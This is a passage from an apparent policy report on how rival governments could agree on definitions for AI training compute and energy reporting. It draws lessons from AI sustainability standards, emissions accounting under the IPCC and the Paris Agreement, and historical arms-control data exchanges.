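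| CEN/CLC/TR 18145 | CEN-CENELEC | Technical report, published 2025 | Not in its published description |
| prEN 18287 | CEN-CENELEC | Draft | Not in its published description |
| ISO/IEC TR 25953 | SC 39 | Working draft since June 2026 | Not in its title or scope so far |

Three of the six are technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements for companies. One of them, ISO/IEC's TR 20226, *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), gives an overview and some "potential metrics", such as processor energy, PUE and carbon. It costs 204 Swiss francs, whereas ITU and ETSI publish their standards free, a difference that matters if a law is going to refer to one.

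The most developed text is L.1801, which ETSI publishes as *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026). It applies life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's effects from raw materials to disposal. Companies must report the energy used for training and for inference separately. They must also distinguish initial training, which they can meter, from later retraining, which they will usually have to estimate.

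L.1801 settles some of the disputes over energy and emissions. For carbon, it prefers counting the emissions of the electricity a company has contracted to buy over using the local grid's average. This is closer to Google's method than to Mistral's. Under the standard, a model that learned from a teacher model should be assigned part of the teacher's footprint, in proportion to the expected use of the models derived from the teacher. At the invented run's energy per operation, the teacher would have used about 43 GWh, and five equally popular students would each be assigned about 9 GWh. The developer would have to forecast their popularity, and ETSI advises caution because use keeps growing.

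A company in a shared building may also choose whether to divide the impact by energy or by time, as long as the method is "suitable". In the earlier example of two tenants, the invented developer's share was 64 GWh when divided by electricity. If both tenants ran their machines the whole time, dividing by time would give each of them 40 GWh. Companies also choose their own system boundary, within limits, so two companies could both comply and still report figures that aren't comparable.

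L.1801 doesn't cover national totals, which are what rival governments would exchange. ITU has a separate project for country-level figures, supported by Nokia, the French operator Orange, China Unicom and CAICT, a Chinese government institute. ITU's target date for the project was November 2026. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), a joint map by experts from ISO, ITU and IEEE, lists it for 2027 and describes all such dates as very uncertain.

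The draft prEN 18287 matters most for EU law, because it is the only one of the six that could become a listed European standard. CEN-CENELEC describes it as a harmonized way to calculate the environmental impact of AI, with reporting guidelines. ETSI says work began in autumn 2024 and that CEN-CENELEC formally approved the project a year later.

Drafting takes much longer than voting. L.1801 came into force about three months after the study group's consent, but a closely related ITU project with the same backers, *Guidelines for Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Greenhouse gas emissions*, dates from the 2022–2024 study period. IEEE's *Standard for Measurement of Environmental Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (P7100) was still unfinished in September 2026, after 27 months. At fivefold growth a year, the training compute of leading language models would have risen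 about 37-fold in that time.

### The missing definition of training compute

L.1801 comes closest to covering training compute in an annex of example data, which lists "Training FLOPs" as something a company might collect but doesn't say which activities to include. The list of abbreviations defines FLOP as floating point operations *per second*, which is a speed. Under that definition, the invented developer would report about 2 × 10^19 for its pre-training run instead of 7.2 × 10^25.

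Other organizations' terms are no clearer. The Coalition for Sustainable AI defines "AI compute" as the hardware, software and even the electricity grid behind a model. IEEE's page for its P7100 project gives energy use as an example of "compute intensity". But P7100's drafters plan to report FLOP per job and FLOP per kilowatt-hour, according to the G7 French Presidency, and both measures require a count of operations. P7100 is the most likely of the current projects to produce a definition, if its drafters decide what counts as part of a "job".

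ITU's *Hardware & Computing Power Benchmark* lists standards from 2020 and 2022 for testing AI chips and clusters on sample workloads, and a 2025 report on the power efficiency of systems that train large models. These would help governments compare the speed of different chips and perhaps convert between national capacity figures, but they don't give the total for a training run.

The gap probably exists because these committees started from environmental concerns, whereas compute thresholds came from safety law. SC 42 has already defined some of the necessary terms, though. L.1801 takes its definitions of "parameter", "token" and "training" from SC 42's vocabulary, and the formula 6 × P × D needs all three. SC 42 defines training as using data to determine or improve a model's parameters. Read narrowly, that covers the invented run's pre-training and reinforcement learning, or 8.2 × 10^25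 FLOP, but not its synthetic data or teacher model. Someone would still have to define an operation and decide whether to count inactive parameters and the disputed activities.

### How PUE became a shared metric

All three jurisdictions use PUE, which The Green Grid, an industry association, introduced in 2007. ISO and IEC published it as an international standard in 2016, and CENELEC approved a European one, EN 50600-4-2, the same year. The EU made reporting compulsory in 2024, 17 years after the metric was introduced, and kept the formula unchanged. In China, GB 40879-2021 grades sites by an "electric energy ratio", which corresponds to PUE, and the government's targets use PUE by name. In the United States, the EIA asked for PUE in its pilot surveys.

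The remaining differences concern the inputs. Under ISO/IEC's *Power usage effectiveness (PUE)* (2025), the final proof of the current edition, operators can measure the computing equipment's energy at the output of the backup batteries (Category 1), the output of the distribution units (Category 2) or the equipment itself (Category 3). They must state which category they used. If the invented site uses 75 GWh in total, including 64 GWh in its servers and 2 GWh lost between the batteries and the servers, its PUE is 1.17 in Category 3 and 1.14 in Category 1.

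That small gap could change a site's grade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets the EU's reporting method, uses Category 1. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft energy label, would give class A to sites with a PUE of 1.15 or less. The invented site would be in class A if measured at the batteries but class B if measured at the servers. ISO/IEC recommends Category 2 or 3 for PUE values this low.

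Definitions also differ on cooling from outside the site. If a data center buys chilled water, ISO/IEC converts it to electricity with the supplier's own factor, or 0.4 if the factor is unknown. If the invented site used 69 GWh of electricity and bought 20 GWh of cooling, the default factor would give a total of 77 GWh and a PUE of 1.20. A supplier that needed only 0.2 kWh of electricity per kWh of cooling would lower these to 73 GWh and 1.14. Counting only the electricity at the site's own meter would give a PUE of 1.08.

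The EU and ISO/IEC also treat fuel differently. The EU counts gas and other fuels that a site burns for cooling, while the current ISO/IEC edition, published in January 2026, doesn't require operators to measure fuel at the boundary. Burning 10 GWh of gas would add 0.16 to the invented site's PUE under the EU rules. The ISO/IEC rule on fuel is one of the changes in the 2026 edition. EU law still refers to EN 50600-4-2 "or equivalent", so it's unclear whether an operator that follows the new ISO/IEC edition would comply.

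The biggest disagreement is over what PUE is for. ISO/IEC says operators "shall not" use it to compare data centers, because climate, workload and backup equipment all affect it. The European Commission (2026) expects its rating scheme to make comparison easier, at least within a region. China uses PUE to decide which data centers may be built. The draft EU label still needed approval from member states and the European Parliament when Linklaters described it in *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, and the law firm expected it to apply from August 2027.

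These differences change the PUE of a typical site by about a tenth, which is tolerable for most purposes. But disputes over how to count training compute can double the total, so a committee that agreed only on a formula, as happened with PUE, would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Do technical committees still work across rivalries?

Participants in international standards-setting told Kerry that Chinese delegates have often been constructive. They also said that attempts to game the process have had little success because it weeds out weak proposals. Western governments spent years urging China to use international standards instead of its own.

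L.1801 is good evidence for this view. ITU lists China Unicom, China Telecom, State Grid and the equipment maker ZTE among L.1801's supporters, along with Nokia, Orange, Colombia and the French telecoms regulator. ITU (2025) also records a joint contribution from Alibaba and Nokia on data collection. Governments need little trust to agree on a definition, because agreeing reveals no information and does them no harm if a rival later lies.

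No American company or agency is among the supporters that ITU lists. The Coalition for Sustainable AI has contributors from the United States, Europe and several Asian countries, but none from China. Each group includes at most two of the three jurisdictions. JTC 1 is the committee where all three regularly vote, and it held its November 2025 plenary in Chengdu.

The G7's overview of May 2026 has the same gap. The G7 asked for it under a work plan on energy and AI, and France published it during its G7 presidency. It lists 13 voluntary ways to measure or report AI's use of energy and other resources, including the ITU, IEEE and CEN-CENELEC texts, Google's and Mistral's studies, and several free software tools. China isn't a G7 member, and no Chinese organization leads any of the 13, although Chinese companies backed L.1801.

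The overview also omits much of what a common reporting system would need. It covers only voluntary work, so it leaves out legal requirements such as Annex XI and the EU's data center reports. It leaves out PUE, the one metric all three jurisdictions use, and mentions FLOP only in the entry for P7100. It lists TR 20226 as covering only inference, although that report has a section on AI training. The overview is a useful catalogue of environmental tools, but a drafter who started from it would miss the compute side of reporting.

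Sceptics also point to contests for influence over standards. Kerry accepts that China has tried to steer 5G and 6G standards toward its own interests, but worries as much about the response. The US strategy gives the federal government a leading role in standards on national security, and Kerry warns that a broad reading of "national security" would weaken the consensus system. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission write its own specifications in limited circumstances if the standards fall short.

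The definition of training compute is more exposed to political interference than that of PUE. A PUE of 1.3 reveals little of military value, but a government might well treat a count of a rival's training runs as a security matter and take over the definition from the committee. Delegates would also have commercial reasons to disagree. For example, developers that rely on distillation would gain from a rule that left out the teacher model's compute. Kerry's evidence from telecoms is encouraging, but it doesn't show that committees can handle a definition that decides which companies the law covers.

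The committees acknowledge that speed is a weakness. In its business plan, SC 39 warns that AI may change so fast that some standards become obsolete before anyone adopts them. It also says that diverging national rules could make its standards less useful, and that agreeing on universal indicators can be slow and contentious.

Standards bodies also don't collect declarations or check them. The Coalition for Sustainable AI lists the lack of enforcement and the shortage of good data among the main obstacles to its work. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* recommends working with national regulators to help create a global reporting framework for AI energy and emissions data, so ITU sees this as work still to do. For PUE, EU law rather than the standard requires operators to keep records of their meters for ten years.

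### Which body for which definition

SC 42 looks like the best choice for training compute. All three jurisdictions can vote in JTC 1, SC 42 already defines the basic terms, and CEN-CENELEC could adopt the resulting standard for use in EU law. SC 42 should start with a short standard for the itemized accounts that Casper and colleagues propose, so that delegates could agree on how to calculate compute even while their governments disagreed about thresholds.

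IEEE might finish sooner, because P7100 is already under way and needs a FLOP count. But the experts and companies in an IEEE ballot don't vote on behalf of governments, so an IEEE standard would be a weaker basis for an agreement between rivals. It would make sense for SC 42 to build on whatever P7100 produces.

The energy definitions need less new work. Governments could use L.1801 for individual models and the ISO/IEC standard for sites, and settle the choices that both leave open, such as the PUE category and how to divide a shared building. They should also cite a specific edition of each standard. Otherwise, a revision like the 2026 change to fuel would alter some countries' figures and not others'.

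## What emissions accounting teaches

Governments with opposed interests have already agreed on one way to count greenhouse gas emissions. Rich and poor countries have argued for more than thirty years about who should cut emissions and who should pay, but they calculate emissions by the same method.

### One method for opposed interests

The method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. In the mid-1990s it published its first guidelines for national inventories, which are accounts of a country's emissions, source by source. The basic formula is

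Emissions = activity × emission factor

For coal, the activity is the amount burned and the emission factor is the carbon dioxide released per unit. The IPCC publishes default factors, so a country that knows how much fuel it burns can estimate its emissions without measuring them at the chimney. Most governments already collected fuel statistics for taxes and planning.

The guidelines offer three tiers of methods. In Tier 1, a country multiplies its national statistics by the IPCC's default emission factors. In Tier 2, it replaces the defaults with factors measured for its own fuels. In Tier 3, it uses detailed models or data from individual plants. A country should use the higher tiers for its largest sources and can use Tier 1 for the rest.

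Estimates can differ considerably between tiers. By the IPCC's defaults, a tonne of ordinary bituminous coal contains 25.8 gigajoules of energy and releases 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, so burning a million tonnes releases 2.44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. In Chinese statistics, the country's raw coal averages about 20.9 gigajoules per tonne. With that figure, the estimate falls by almost a fifth, to 1.98 million tonnes.

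Agreement was probably easier because the method did not commit any country to limiting its emissions. A developing country could accept the formula, file a Tier 1 estimate and still refuse any limit.

### From two reporting systems to one

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for developed countries only. Those countries also filed detailed inventories every year, while developing countries reported less often and in less detail. In 2012, China was already the largest emitter but still did not publish official annual estimates of its carbon dioxide emissions.

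The Kyoto Protocol had strict inventory rules for the countries it bound. Expert reviewers could replace a doubtful estimate with a cautious one of their own, and a country with a poor inventory could lose access to the treaty's carbon market, as Greece did for several months in 2008.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has much weaker sanctions but covers almost every country. All countries now report under the same guidelines and on the same timetable, according to C2ES, an American climate policy nonprofit. Each country files a biennial transparency report. *Biennial Transparency Reports*, a page by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), lists its contents as the national inventory, progress toward the country's own target and its climate policies, with the figures in common tables.

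The first reports were due by 31 December 2024. Moosmann (2025), in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, counted 86 by the deadline. Reporting is optional for the 75 least developed countries and small island states, and 13 of them reported. Of the 120 countries that had to report, 73 (61%) did so on time. China, the United States and the European Union all met the deadline. India missed it but filed an older type of report the same day.

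Moosmann suggests that some countries may have been late because of limited resources, slow approval and trouble with the electronic forms, which the secretariat was still changing in December 2024. Dozens more countries filed later. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, a brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, counted 138 reports by October 2026.

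Developing countries that lack the capacity for a full report can use "flexibility" provisions to leave parts out. Each country decides whether it needs them, but it must name the gap and estimate when the gap will close. Sustainability Magazine's *COP30* reports that 47 of the 66 developing countries that had filed by then used at least one provision. China used one to omit its emissions projections, according to Moosmann's list.

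After a country files its emissions report, experts nominated by governments check it against the guidelines and recommend improvements, but they don't inspect power stations. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* reports 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, involving more than 300 experts. UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft of a wider political decision from the November 2026 climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, gives a total of 112 reviews. Reviews have continued while political negotiations have stalled. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the pact the hosts proposed in Antalya.

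A country that reports its emissions badly faces few consequences. The Paris compliance committee calls itself "non-adversarial and non-punitive" in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Public pressure was supposed to make up for the lack of penalties, but the Center for Global Sustainability found that governments and campaigners had given the public stage of the reviews far less attention than the system's designers expected.

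### The United States walks out

The United States filed its first report four weeks before President Trump took office, then withdrew from the Paris Agreement, effective 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). A month after that exit took effect, it gave notice that it would also leave the underlying climate convention on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, which also covers the US exit from the IPCC, says no other country has announced a withdrawal from the convention. In November the United States stayed away from the annual talks for the second year running, but Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, found American governors and lawmakers there promising that the country would return to the Paris Agreement.

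The United States stopped reporting its emissions before its membership in the UN climate convention ended. The convention requires it to submit an annual inventory by 15 April. In 2025 the government failed to publish one for the first time in nearly 30 years, according to CBS News, which obtained the data anyway. The US row in UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026) is blank.

*Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, an unofficial university inventory, has filled the gap. It covers 1990 to 2024 and follows the official inventories closely enough to continue the series. This was possible because the method and most American fuel statistics are public. Outsiders could not do the same for compute, even with an agreed formula, because companies do not disclose how many chips they use or for how many hours.

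### Two totals for one country

A common method doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2012) calculated China's emissions twice, once from the national energy statistics and once by adding up the statistics of 30 provinces. Both calculations used the IPCC's approach and the same emission factors, so only the fuel data differed.

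| China, 2010 | National statistics | Sum of provinces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide (million tonnes) | 7,693 | 9,084 | 18% |
| Raw coal (million tonnes) | 3,163 | 3,910 | 24% |

The gap of 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide was about as large as Japan's annual emissions. China's statistics bureau attributed the differences in its energy totals to the factors it used to convert fuels to a common unit. Guan and colleagues could test this explanation because the yearbooks also listed coal in tonnes, which need no conversion, and they found that those figures differed too.

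They offered two other explanations. Small firms produced 31% of China's coal in 2009, and most of them lacked proper energy records and staff qualified to report them. Officials also had reasons to misreport energy use. Local governments were judged on economic growth, so they tended to overstate output and then energy use to match it. The central government had promised to use energy more efficiently, which encouraged under-reporting. The provinces' totals for cement, pig iron and steel differed from the national ones by only 2% to 3%, so the discrepancy was mostly in the fuel data.

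Guan and colleagues didn't settle which total was right, but China's statistics bureau later moved toward the higher one. In 2015, after a nationwide economic census found gaps in the data on small companies, the bureau raised its coal figures for every year back to 2000. The figure for 2012 rose 17%, from about 3.5 to 4.1 billion tonnes. If power stations and factories burned all the extra coal, it released about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that earlier estimates had missed.

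The census suggests bad bookkeeping at least as much as cheating. Coal is unusually easy to count because it is heavy and taxed, yet an error of 17% lasted for years. A country's first declaration of its AI chips could easily be that far off without anyone lying. The bureau did well to revise the whole series. China's industry ministry has not done this for computing capacity, so readers have had to guess how much of the eightfold jump in its figures was new hardware.

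### The gas that gave a factory away

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. Under a separate treaty, the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end production by 2010, and they reported that they had done so. Emissions should have kept falling, but they rose from 2013, and scientists who measure the gas in the air published the discovery in 2018.

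The scientists could detect extra emissions without any government's figures because CFC-11 has no natural source, mixes through the whole atmosphere, and breaks down slowly at a known rate. The amount in the air therefore falls each year by a predictable quantity, minus whatever people emit. If it falls more slowly than expected, somebody is emitting more.

Identifying who is responsible for emissions takes monitoring stations close to the source. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) combined measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with models of how the wind carries pollution. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the scientists' own account in Dialogue Earth, reports that eastern China's CFC-11 emissions were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017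 than before, with the increase mostly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

People on the ground identified who was using the CFC-11. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already documented widespread illegal use in China's foam industry (*New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*), and The Conversation (2019) reports that the Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal production sites. By 2019 eastern China's annual CFC-11 emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, below the 7,200 tonnes of the years before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021).

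This is the best case for outside checking, and it was still slow and incomplete. The extra emissions went undiscovered for five years. Eastern China accounted for 40% to 60% or more of the global increase, and according to The Conversation's article, gaps in the monitoring network made regional emissions hard to detect. The stations also measure only the gas that escapes. Much of the gas stays in the foam for decades, so the illegal factories must have made more than the stations detected.

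Atmospheric measurements are a weaker check on reported carbon dioxide emissions, because plants, soils and oceans emit and absorb far more of the gas than people do. Even so, Guan and colleagues cite satellite data that pointed to under-reported coal use in China.

Atmospheric measurements can be used to check reported emissions, but compute has no equivalent. A finished training run leaves no trace that spreads around the world for a rival to measure from its own territory. A data center's electricity use and waste heat can be detected only locally, and they show that its machines are busy but not what they are calculating.

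For AI compute, the closest substitute for a measured global total is the output of the chip factories. Suppose chipmakers' records show ten million AI chips sold, but governments declare only eight million in total. The other two million were left out of the declarations, or some of them have worn out. As with the first CFC-11 measurements, the gap would reveal a problem without showing who caused it. But anyone can sample air, while only a few companies in a few countries hold the chip records, and China and the United States would have little reason to trust figures from each other's firms.

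### Two ways to count a company's electricity

Companies count emissions under different rules from countries. Many follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a voluntary standard that calls for two figures for purchased electricity. Trellis, a news site on corporate sustainability, explains that the location-based figure reflects the grids where a company operates, while the market-based figure deducts its renewable energy contracts. Google's two figures differ by a factor of 3.7.

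The Protocol is revising these rules for the first time in over a decade, and the dispute is over time of day. A company can currently set a year's solar power against a year's consumption, including what it used at night. The proposed rule would require it to match its consumption hour by hour with power that could reach its grid.

The invented training run shows what is at stake. It used about 62 GWh at the site, day and night. Suppose the developer buys 62 GWh of solar power generated over the same weeks, and that the panels cover its demand for eight hours in every 24. At 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's average for its grids, the results are:

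| Method | Matched by solar contracts | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Contracts don't count | 21,400 tonnes |
| Market-based, annual matching | 62 GWh | 0 |
| Market-based, hourly matching | 21 GWh | 14,300 tonnes |

Trellis reports that only 22% of commenters strongly favored hourly matching. GHG Protocol (2026) lists low support among the main themes of the feedback. In *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, Nellissery and Todea (2026) found near-universal support for a clause protecting existing contracts. They expect no further consultation until the second quarter of 2027.

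The opposition isn't surprising, since companies signed large contracts under the old rule. Some of their objections may be sound, because hourly data is harder to get. But the episode suggests that drafters have only one good chance to set a definition, before companies build businesses around it.

A less-discussed part of the revision looks worth copying. Companies would have to calculate the location-based figure with the most precise emission factor that is free, public and from a credible source. This would stop them from choosing a rougher factor when it makes their emissions look lower, without requiring them to buy data.

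### Making silence expensive

Under the EU's carbon border levy, importers of goods such as steel and cement pay for the emissions from making them. A foreign steel mill has no duty to report to the EU, so the levy is designed to make importers pay more when data is missing. O'Melveny, a law firm, explains that importers without reliable data must use a default value for the product and the country it comes from. The EU then adds a mark-up of 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028.

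Suppose an importer buys 1,000 tonnes of steel with a hypothetical default value of two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne. In 2028 an importer using the default would pay for 2,600 tonnes of emissions. If the mill could prove that it emits only 1.5 tonnes per tonne of steel, the importer would pay for 1,500, which gives the mill a good reason to install meters.

A mill that emits three tonnes per tonne of product will use the default instead of reporting its own emissions if the default is lower. The default therefore has to be near the high end of the emissions range, not at the average. McCloskey's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that for some major import categories with more than 30 data points, the drafters took the 90th percentile, the value that only a tenth of producers exceed. Defaults also need updating. The European Commission must revise them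 by December 2027, and has already had to issue a correction that added missing values and changed how it handles rounding.

A compute rule could treat utilization the same way. If a developer didn't document its utilization, the regulator would assume 60%, the top of Erben and colleagues' range. The hypothetical run's pre-training would then count as exceeding the American states' threshold until the developer used logs to document 40% utilization. For energy, a developer without meters would have to report its servers' full rated power, which is more than they use.

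This approach works only on companies that want the lower figure and need the regulator's permission to sell. The EU can use it on imports because it controls its own border, but no government has similar control over a rival's military data centers.

### What transfers to compute, and what doesn't

The formula transfers almost unchanged. Training compute from the hardware side is an activity (chips × hours) multiplied by a factor (peak speed × utilization), so drafters could borrow the tiers too:

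| Tier | Carbon dioxide from fuel | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National fuel statistics × IPCC default factor | Chip-hours × rated speed × a high default utilization |
| 2 | National fuel statistics × the country's own factor | Chip-hours × rated speed × measured utilization |
| 3 | Data from individual plants | Tokens processed × operations per token, from the model's design |

A form with tiers would let a government with poor data take part from the first year, as long as it stated which tier it used. The form should also ask for the number of chips of each type and the hours they ran, because Guan and colleagues could reject the official explanation only because the yearbooks listed plain quantities. Governments should recalculate earlier years whenever they change a method. They can agree on all of this before agreeing on any limit, as developing countries did with emissions.

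Emissions reporting is too slow to be a model for reporting AI compute. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) describes reports filed by April 2025 with data only up to 2022. That delay is tolerable for coal, but at fivefold growth a year, the training compute of the leading language models rises 25-fold in two years. A compute declaration would have to be quarterly, or at worst annual, to be of much use.

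Secrecy is a harder problem, because few governments regard their coal consumption as a military secret, whereas the size and location of AI clusters increasingly look like one. Governments would therefore be much more resistant to UN-style expert review, in which foreign specialists read a detailed report and ask questions, and they might refuse to publish tables at all.

The number of countries also matters. The Paris system continued after losing its second-largest emitter because well over a hundred other countries still had reasons to report. An exchange between the United States, the EU and China would not survive a similar loss. If either of the two leading AI powers left, the other would have little reason to keep declaring its chips to the EU.

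## What arms-control data exchanges teach

Military rivals have exchanged figures on warships, nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons for about a century, even though governments have more reason to hide their weapons than their coal consumption. Some of the definitions they used worked well, and others made cheating easier.

### How to weigh a battleship

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships at great expense. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The treaty also limited each new capital ship to 35,000 tons, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference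 on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

A cap on warship tonnage needs a rule for weighing ships, because a ship's weight changes by thousands of tons as it takes on and burns fuel. The treaty used "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully crewed, armed and supplied for war, but "without fuel or reserve feed-water on board", in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. (Feed water is the fresh water that boilers turn into steam.) Leaving out fuel suited Britain and the United States, whose ships had to cross oceans and would otherwise have had to give up guns or armor to carry enough fuel.

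Only new ships had to follow the common rule. Existing ships kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, and the treaty listed each one by name. The five navies therefore didn't have to reweigh their fleets, but the starting list mixed units, with the French and Italian ships in metric tons.

For each new ship, a government had to tell the others its displacement, its length and width, its depth in the water, and the dates when work began and ended. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but outsiders could check the displacement against the dimensions:

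Weight = length × width × depth in the water × share of that box the hull fills × density of seawater

Suppose a battleship is 230 meters long and 33 wide, sits 9 meters deep in the water, and its underwater hull fills 60% of a box with those dimensions. It weighs about 42,000 tonnes, or 41,300 of the treaty's slightly heavier tons. To pass it off as a 35,000-ton ship, its government would have to declare a depth of 7.6 meters. A government would lie about the depth because it is under water and changes with the load, while anyone with a good photograph can estimate the length and width.

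Designers began by exploiting the definitions in the Washington Naval Treaty. Britain's Nelson-class battleships carried water in their sides to absorb torpedo explosions. Because the boilers could also use this water, the navy classed it as reserve feed water, which the treaty did not count toward a ship's displacement. Japan designed the aircraft carrier *Ryūjō* to displace less than 10,000 tons because the treaty defined a carrier as a ship above that size.

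Italy misreported the tonnage of its warships. Its Zara-class cruisers weighed more than 11,000 tons against a limit of 10,000, and its Littorio-class battleships exceeded 40,000 against a limit of 35,000. In 1936, an explosion forced one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, into dock at Gibraltar, a British base, where the dockyard staff quietly worked out that it was overweight.

Detecting a breach of the naval limits did little to stop it. When Britain objected to French battleship building that broke the limits, France replied that Britain had undermined the peace settlement by making a naval deal with Germany. Japan left the naval treaty at the end of 1936, and in 1938 it refused to say whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons. The United States, Britain and France took the refusal to mean that it was, and raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

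The powers later repaired the definition. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, they extended the weighing rule to all surface warships in 1930 and added a separate one for submarines. They also closed the carrier loophole. Drafters of a compute rule should expect to make similar repairs, since parties can shift activity into whatever a definition excludes. Developers could easily use the European Commission's exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data to keep compute out of their training totals, much as feed water was left out of a ship's reported weight.

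### Calibrating with a known explosion

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. (One kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT.) Each side had to estimate the other's yields from the earthquake waves that reached foreign seismometers. Seismologists use a formula of this form:

Magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

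The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rock. The Soviet test site in Kazakhstan sits on old, hard rock that carries waves well, while the hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs them. Typical published values are:

| Test site | a | b | Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 3.92 | 0.81 | 5.68 |
| Kazakhstan | 4.45 | 0.75 | 6.08 |

Putting a magnitude of 6.08 from a Kazakh test into the Nevada formula would give about 470 kilotons, three times the true yield. American analysts corrected for the difference in rock but disagreed about how large the correction should be. From 1984, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that the correction was too small. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that the estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance.

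The treaty already contained a remedy. Each side was to give the other the yield, depth, time and location of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, so that seismologists could fit the formula to explosions of known size. But the exchange was to happen only on ratification, and the Reagan administration wouldn't support ratification without better verification. As a result, the two sides didn't exchange the data that might have settled the argument until it was over.

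The Joint Verification Experiment broke the deadlock. In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and they calculated the yield from how fast the cable shortened. The United States put the error of this method at about 30%, compared with a factor of two for seismology. Both sides also recorded the tests on seismometers, which gave them a reference explosion at each site.

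A new protocol in 1990 let each side make such measurements on any of the other's tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed and about seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

Estimating a rival's training compute from its chips requires an assumption about utilization, just as estimating Soviet nuclear test yields from seismic signals required an assumption about Kazakh rock. Suppose a foreign developer repeats the hypothetical pre-training run of 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster that reaches only 25% utilization instead of 40%. The run would need 1.6 times as many chip-hours, so an analyst who assumed 40% would calculate 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly accuse the developer of crossing a 10^26 threshold. Two governments could reduce that risk by running the same small training job on a cluster in each country, with the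 same meters and both teams watching. They should do this as an ordinary scientific exercise before any treaty, because calibration data is most useful while governments are still deciding whether to sign.

### Counting missiles from orbit

In the first limits on strategic missiles, in 1972, the Soviet Union didn't provide data on its own forces, and the negotiators largely worked from American estimates. That changed with SALT II, a treaty signed in June 1979, which included the first agreed data base:

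| June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet chief negotiator reportedly remarked that his side had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. American intelligence already had a good idea of the Soviet totals, so the figures revealed little. The exchange was useful because both sides now agreed on what the categories meant, and either side would have to explain a later change.

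The negotiators chose to count launchers because satellites could see them. A missile can be hidden in a shed, but a silo is a large hole that takes a long time to dig. The negotiators also counted launchers regardless of condition, so the American total included old B-52s parked in the Arizona desert. Where two kinds of launcher looked the same from above, the side that owned them had to accept the higher count or make them look different. The Soviet Union had two missile fields in Ukraine where silos for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked alike, and it agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead. The United States fitted the B-52s that carried cruise missiles with a rounded fairing at the wing root so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

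Satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries. Later treaties dealt with this in different ways:

| Treaty | What a missile counted as | What a heavy bomber counted as |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | One launcher, in a stricter category if its type had been tested with multiple warheads | One launcher |
| START I, 1991 | A fixed number of warheads for its type | One warhead, or usually 8 or 10 if it carried long-range cruise missiles |
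| New START, 2010 | The warheads actually on it | One warhead |

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, though a bomber could carry 16 to 20 weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would find nothing to count, and the negotiators "arbitrarily" settled on one. The rule did not describe firepower accurately, but both sides could apply it and get the same answer.

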